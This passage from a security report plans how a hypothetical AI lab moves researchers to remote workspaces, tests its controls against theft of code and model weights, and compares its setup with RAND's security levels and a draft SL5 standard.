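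Critics expect slower research and resignations. One objection to the developer's proposal is that isolation becomes a greater disadvantage as AI tools improve. An AI company can run its own models inside the network, but it would need a separate agreement with the supplier for each outside coding tool. The companies that returned to local development show that dissatisfaction with remote tools can be serious. Those companies didn't report how many people resigned over the tools, and the fear of departures seems to rest mostly on managers' expectations.

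A rough calculation suggests that a small slowdown across the lab could lose more work than a few resignations. The 110 researchers supply 1,320 person-months of work a year. If the rule slows everyone by 5%, the lab loses 66 person-months. If three researchers leave because of the rule and each takes six months to replace, it loses 18. The estimate for resignations leaves out differences between people, and losing the one researcher who understands a critical system could do far more damage. Anyone who leaves for a competitor also takes the lab's insights along, so a rule that drives people away can harm the secrecy it is meant to protect.

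### Introducing the rule in stages

Weights should come off laptops immediately. For code, the lab should make the remote workspace usable before it removes the alternative.

The lab could start with a six-week pilot of 12 researchers, including a few sceptics, someone with a poor home connection and someone who works with hardware. They would keep their local copies but record each time they went back to them and why. The lab would learn more from a record of ten returns because of a missing debugger than from a satisfaction score.

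The lab then spends about a month fixing the most common causes. It also briefs team leaders, because 57 of the people Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed had learned their security obligations from their manager or coworkers. The three managers in the study had received no security training themselves.

The lab then runs the randomised comparison of research speed. It leaves out the 12 pilot members, who already know the system, and randomly splits everyone else into two groups of 49. The first group gives up its local copies, because a trial that let people fall back on them wouldn't test the actual rule. If the results are acceptable after three months, the second group does the same. Otherwise, the lab fixes the main problems before moving anyone else.

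For each group, the lab first sets the repository server to refuse downloads to laptops, so that people can't replace the clones they lose. It then deletes the existing clones, searches backups for others and replaces any passwords the clones contained. For a week or two, people can hand in old memory sticks and personal copies without punishment.

This order leaves some code on laptops, where malware can reach it, for more than five months after the pilot begins. A lab that has just discovered an intruder may have to move everyone at once and accept a worse start. Otherwise the delay is probably worth it, because copies that researchers hide are harder to remove than copies the lab knows about.

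The lab has to keep measuring after the last group moves. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that companies may mistake a lack of complaints for success. Eight of their interviewees felt that the company had ignored problems they reported, and people who feel ignored may stop reporting problems. Anonymous interviews twice a year, conducted by someone outside the security team, would give the lab a better chance of hearing about new workarounds.

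## Testing the setup and judging what level of attacker it stops

Once every researcher in the hypothetical 200-person lab has moved to a remote workspace, the lab still has to test whether its controls work. A setting may have failed on a few laptops, or a software update may have turned the clipboard back on. Five tests can reveal such problems. The pass marks below are suggestions for this lab and don't come from a published standard. The lab should set its marks before testing begins, because people are tempted to lower them after a bad result.

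| Test | Pass mark | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| Search of returned laptops | No dummy weights, complete source file or usable private key on any of 30 laptops | Normal use leaves little on these laptops, even for a thief who can unlock the disk |
| Replay of copied session tokens | Every service that holds code, documents or messages rejects the copies at once | A thief can't continue these sessions from another computer |
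| Control of one laptop for a working day | Testers get nothing outside the user's two repositories, change no code without a second person's approval and lose access when the session closes | These testers couldn't get beyond what the user can open |
| Simulated gateway breach | Testers reach only the connection broker and the workspaces' login prompts, and staff replace the gateway within four hours | Control of the gateway doesn't by itself open the workspaces |
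| Moving dummy data out | Dummy weights leave at no more than 57 kilobytes an hour, and monitoring stops bulk copying of code within five minutes | The limits hold on every channel the testers tried |

### Running the tests

#### Searching returned laptops

About two weeks before the search, the lab puts marked files in the remote workspaces. They include a dummy checkpoint, a source file with a random phrase in every function, and a private key for a test server. Researchers open these files in their usual tools. The lab then collects 30 laptops at random, without warning, so nobody can delete files first.

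To check the encryption, an examiner tries to read each drive without its key. She then unlocks the drive with the company's recovery key and searches it for the marked files and any real code, including in editor backups, coding agents' logs, browser storage, swap files and crash dumps. A text search can't find code in the image tiles that Microsoft's RDP client saves, so she checks those by eye. The lab also hides a marked file on a spare laptop. If the examiner misses it, the clean results from the other laptops are weak evidence that no code was left on them.

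Checking too few laptops can miss local copies. In the multinational company that Kirlappos and colleagues studied, about one interviewee in ten described keeping local copies because of connection problems. If 11 of the lab's 110 researchers did the same, a random sample of 10 laptops would miss all of them about a third of the time, and a sample of 30 about one time in 40.

Even a perfect result shows only what stays on the disk. Malware on a running laptop could still have read the files while they were open.

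#### Replaying a session token

An administrator logs in to a test account and copies every cookie, token and key file to two other computers on a different network. One should be a laptop the lab manages, because some gateways check only that a device belongs to the company, not that it is the device where the session began.

The test has to include the chat service, the password manager and the cloud console as well as the gateway. A service passes only if it rejects a copied token immediately, because even five minutes is enough time for a thief to copy the lab's whole code base. The administrator should also try the copies after the test user logs out, since some services delete the cookie from the browser without cancelling it on the server. Finally, he should report the original laptop as lost and measure how long the lab takes to end its sessions. Fifteen minutes is a reasonable target.

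If the setup passes, an attacker can't use a copied cookie from another location, as happened in the CircleCI theft. The attacker could still work through the original laptop.

#### Controlling a laptop for a day

A volunteer researcher works on a laptop where the testers already have administrator rights. Her workspace contains two marked dummy repositories, and other dummy projects are in workspaces she can't open. The security staff on duty don't know about the exercise, but a supervisor does and can stop it at any time.

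The testers will almost certainly copy both repositories, because the volunteer can read them. The supervisor records how much they copy and how long the security staff take to notice, but the lab shouldn't count the copying as a failure. The testers also try to open other projects, add a line to the training code and trick the volunteer into approving a file release. After she logs out, they check whether they can get back in.

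From SL3 up, RAND calls for an elite outside red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission. The team needs substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, and it should test what a dishonest employee could do. At SL4, RAND also calls for the team to have experience dealing with intelligence agencies.

Four testers working for one day do four days of work, while the leading state institutions in RAND's fourth class of attacker can put 100 specialists on an operation for a year, or roughly 23,000 working days. Giving the testers the source code and an infected laptop makes up for some of that difference. But if they fail to get beyond the two repositories, the lab still learns little about what a state could do.

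#### Breaching the gateway

The lab takes one of its two gateways out of service and gives the testers full control of it, while staff use the other. This imitates an attacker who has taken over a gateway with a zero-day. Testing a copy of the gateway on a test network would be safer, but that network's firewall might have different rules from the real one.

The testers try to use the gateway to read a test user's traffic, sign in to a workspace and contact the hypervisors, the identity system and the stored logs. MITRE's research network would have failed this test, because attackers moved from its gateway to the systems that ran its virtual machines. Administrators then replace the gateway with one built from the clean image and change its keys, so the lab can combine this test with one of its twice-yearly drills.

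Passing this test shows that the firewall and the workspaces' own login checks would contain a break-in of this kind, but the gateway may still have flaws.

#### Moving dummy data out

Thiergart and colleagues include exfiltration tests, which are attempts to move data out without permission, in their draft SL5 standard and let each organisation decide how often to run them. RAND lists both automated and manual attempts to steal weights at SL4.

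The lab creates three dummy assets: 5 gigabytes of random numbers formatted as a checkpoint, 40 megabytes of invented code and a 2-kilobyte note about an invented technique. Random numbers barely compress, so compression can't distort the measured rate. The testers try to get the assets out through the clipboard, port forwarding, DNS lookups, job logs, the outbox and the screen. They also use several channels at once, because the total may be too high even if each channel stays under its own limit.

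The pass mark for weights, 57 kilobytes an hour, comes from RAND's 1% yearly limit with its tenfold safety margin. Some rate limiters allow short bursts, so the test should last a full day and let out no more than about 1.4 megabytes. For code, testers who page through the screen for five minutes at one image a second get about 1.5% of the total. The lab can't set a useful pass mark for the note, because one photograph captures it.

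### What RAND expects at each level

The five tests check the controls the lab already has. To find missing controls, the lab can compare its setup with RAND's two sets of benchmarks, one for weights and one for insights. The table lists the requirements that most affect remote work. Each level includes everything in the levels below it, and each insight level also includes the measures for weights at the same level.

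| Level | RAND on weights | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on insights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Weights only on servers; strict remote-work policies; outside security reviews | Disk encryption; central management of laptops and phones; approved browser extensions only |
| 3 | Weights used only through interfaces that make copying hard; two independent layers of security | Controls on clipboard and screen capture; no personal devices or removable storage; detailed inspections of selected devices |
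| 4 | Limited devices, such as Chromebooks; secure hardware for access; four independent layers of security | Remote work only from approved fixed locations; no AI coding assistants that send data to outside companies |
| 5 | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for models in production use; eight independent layers of security | No remote work |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn against using the benchmarks as a compliance checklist, because a company may reach the same goal by other means. The benchmarks are more useful for identifying setups that consistently fall short of what experts expect.

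Many ordinary virtual desktops would fall short at level 3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues forbid personal devices for this work, even when remote desktop access is technically possible. Pixel streaming leaves no files on a home computer, but the LastPass case supports the ban because a keylogger on an engineer's home computer captured the password to his work vault. Their clipboard rule, which covers the remote session as well as the laptop, limits or blocks copying, printing and screen capture to anything the company doesn't manage. The company has to authorise and monitor each exception.

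Level 3 also covers data that a laptop writes to disk automatically, so the company turns off hibernation on devices that access insights and encrypts their swap files. It selects some devices for detailed inspection, which can include taking them apart to look for hidden radios or keyloggers that a forensic search of the disk would miss.

At level 4, a Chromebook with a hardware key may meet the device requirements for weights, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow remote access to insights only from a small set of approved offices. These offices need physical protection, a suitable connection and monitoring. The rule excludes trains, hotels and shared workspaces, even over a VPN, and few homes could meet it.

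One reason for the rule is that people can read a screen without touching the computer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which friendly hackers captured sensitive information by sight in 91% of attempts. Almost half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. A company has less control over who can see an employee's screen on a train than in its office.

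Level 4 also includes canary traps, which are slightly different versions of the same secret. If three teams each get a training recipe with a different harmless change to one setting, the lab can tell which team a leaked copy came from. Unlike a watermark on the screen, the changed setting survives when someone retypes the recipe. The trap only works after the lab has found the leaked copy, and a thief with two versions can compare them to find the changes.

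### Why the SL5 draft rules out thin clients at home

A thin client at home needs a connection from outside the company, and the network in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues has none. RAND similarly said in 2024 that standard products and methods couldn't protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

People may use the SL5 network only inside a "Red Zone", a secure area built to a version of the US government's rules for its most sensitive intelligence, so a private line to the employee's home wouldn't solve the problem. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with shielding against radio signals. Windows are generally forbidden, as are wireless devices, cameras and microphones. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone without the company's highest level of personnel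 clearance needs a constant escort.

These rules apply to any system with network access to the protected information, so even a zero client, which stores nothing, has to be inside a Red Zone. It still displays secrets, and its monitor and cables give off signals that a well-equipped spy may be able to pick up from outside the room.

A lab could build secure offices near where its researchers live instead of having all staff work beside the data centre. The draft gives San Francisco as an example location. Each link between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers.

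The draft is version 0.1, and Thiergart and colleagues expect to change it considerably. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. A company can change its software in six months, but it needs years to plan and construct a building like this.

#### Thin clients inside a secure building

Thin clients still help inside a Red Zone, mainly by keeping storage away from the desks, as in the lab's guarded room for weights. They also give the security team simpler devices to inspect. But guards and exit searches would make even a normal computer hard to steal, so thin clients add less there than they would in someone's home.

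A lab that uses thin clients still needs monitoring. The SANS Institute (2026) recommends endpoint protection, logging and monitoring inside isolated networks, along with constant checks on users and devices. With zero clients, the lab has to do most of this on the host computers. At SL4, RAND wants companies to audit the source code of hardware used on devices, so before buying 100 zero clients, the lab should ask whether the maker will provide the firmware's code.

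Thin clients also don't let researchers program where the weights are kept. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding in the enclaves that hold the most sensitive models. Researchers write and try code on the wider isolated network, then test and sign it before it can run in an enclave. A thin client is most useful on that wider network, where people spend the day reading and editing code.

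### Where RAND's experts disagreed

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its work on model weights. They largely agreed on the first two security levels, but some wanted the third (SL3) to be slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop every class of attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

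The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. The experts gave very different estimates of how much these measures would help and how much they would cost.

The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted in 2025 generally agreed that strict measures were necessary for security and that their costs were high. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption for a particular organisation. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity also doubted the value of soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against state attackers.

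Testing can help with the factual part of the 2024 dispute. A lab can measure how much a limited laptop slows its researchers and how much data testers can still take. Testing can't determine how much a two-year lead in training methods is worth to its owners or to a rival country. Both groups of experts gave their judgement, and neither report includes measurements of how much research a company would lose at SL4 or SL5.

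### Scoring the 200-person lab

Suppose the lab passes three of the five tests. It fails the laptop search because one researcher ran a coding agent locally and the agent's log contains a complete source file. It fails the token test because its chat service accepts a copied cookie for 12 hours.

The chat service is the more serious problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a fictional company, FrontierOrg, where a researcher asks a colleague how a secret training recipe depends on the data. Without compartments, the colleague pastes the entire recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read. An attacker who takes over any of their accounts gets a technique worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs. Remote workspaces don't prevent this, because the recipe has already left them. At level 2, the team that owns the recipe sends only a summary of how its efficiency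 changes with the data, which is all the researcher needs.

The lab should score each level by its weakest result instead of averaging the results. RAND found that experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which ones matter most, so any weights in an average would be guesses. The scores below assume that the lab has fixed the coding agent but has only a small security team and no programme for detecting dishonest employees.

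| Level | Weights | Code and insights | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Met | Met | Forgotten accounts and exposed passwords |
| 2 | Met | Not met until the chat service rejects copied tokens | Chat messages |
| 3 | Not met | Not met | Employees with legitimate access |
| 4 | Not met | Not met | Work from home |
| 5 | Not met | Not met | Connections to the internet |

The lab meets level 1 but can easily fall below it. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even amateurs could use exposed credentials, incorrect settings and former employees as routes in. The lab should therefore check every month that former employees' accounts no longer work.

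The organization can reach level 2 for code and insights within weeks by changing the chat service's settings or replacing the service. It should also make sharing summaries normal, because an attacker who hijacks an open chat session doesn't need to copy a token.

Level 3 needs more people and different working practices. RAND calls for a stronger security team than at level 2, with practical experience of advanced persistent threat groups. The lab also has to screen new staff, watch for unusual behaviour and turn its projects into formal compartments, each with a list of who has access. Researchers could still work from home on company laptops. A researcher could photograph her screen at home, but narrow compartments would limit what she could see.

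To reach level 4 for code and insights, the lab would have to give up ordinary home working. If each of the 110 researchers works from home two days a week, it would need an average of 44 more desks a day in approved offices. It would also have to replace the laptops that run a remote IDE with more limited devices. For the weights, the lab would need a hardware-enforced limit on the reviewed interface's output, because that interface connects the protected model to workspaces that people can reach from outside.

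To reach level 5, the lab would have to disconnect the whole research network and move its users into secure rooms, so improving the gateway or the laptops doesn't help. The 12 people in the guarded room already work without an outside connection, but their room would also need the shielding, entry controls and vetted staff that the draft standard requires. If the lab thinks it may need level 5 by 2029, it should look for a suitable building while still working towards level 3.
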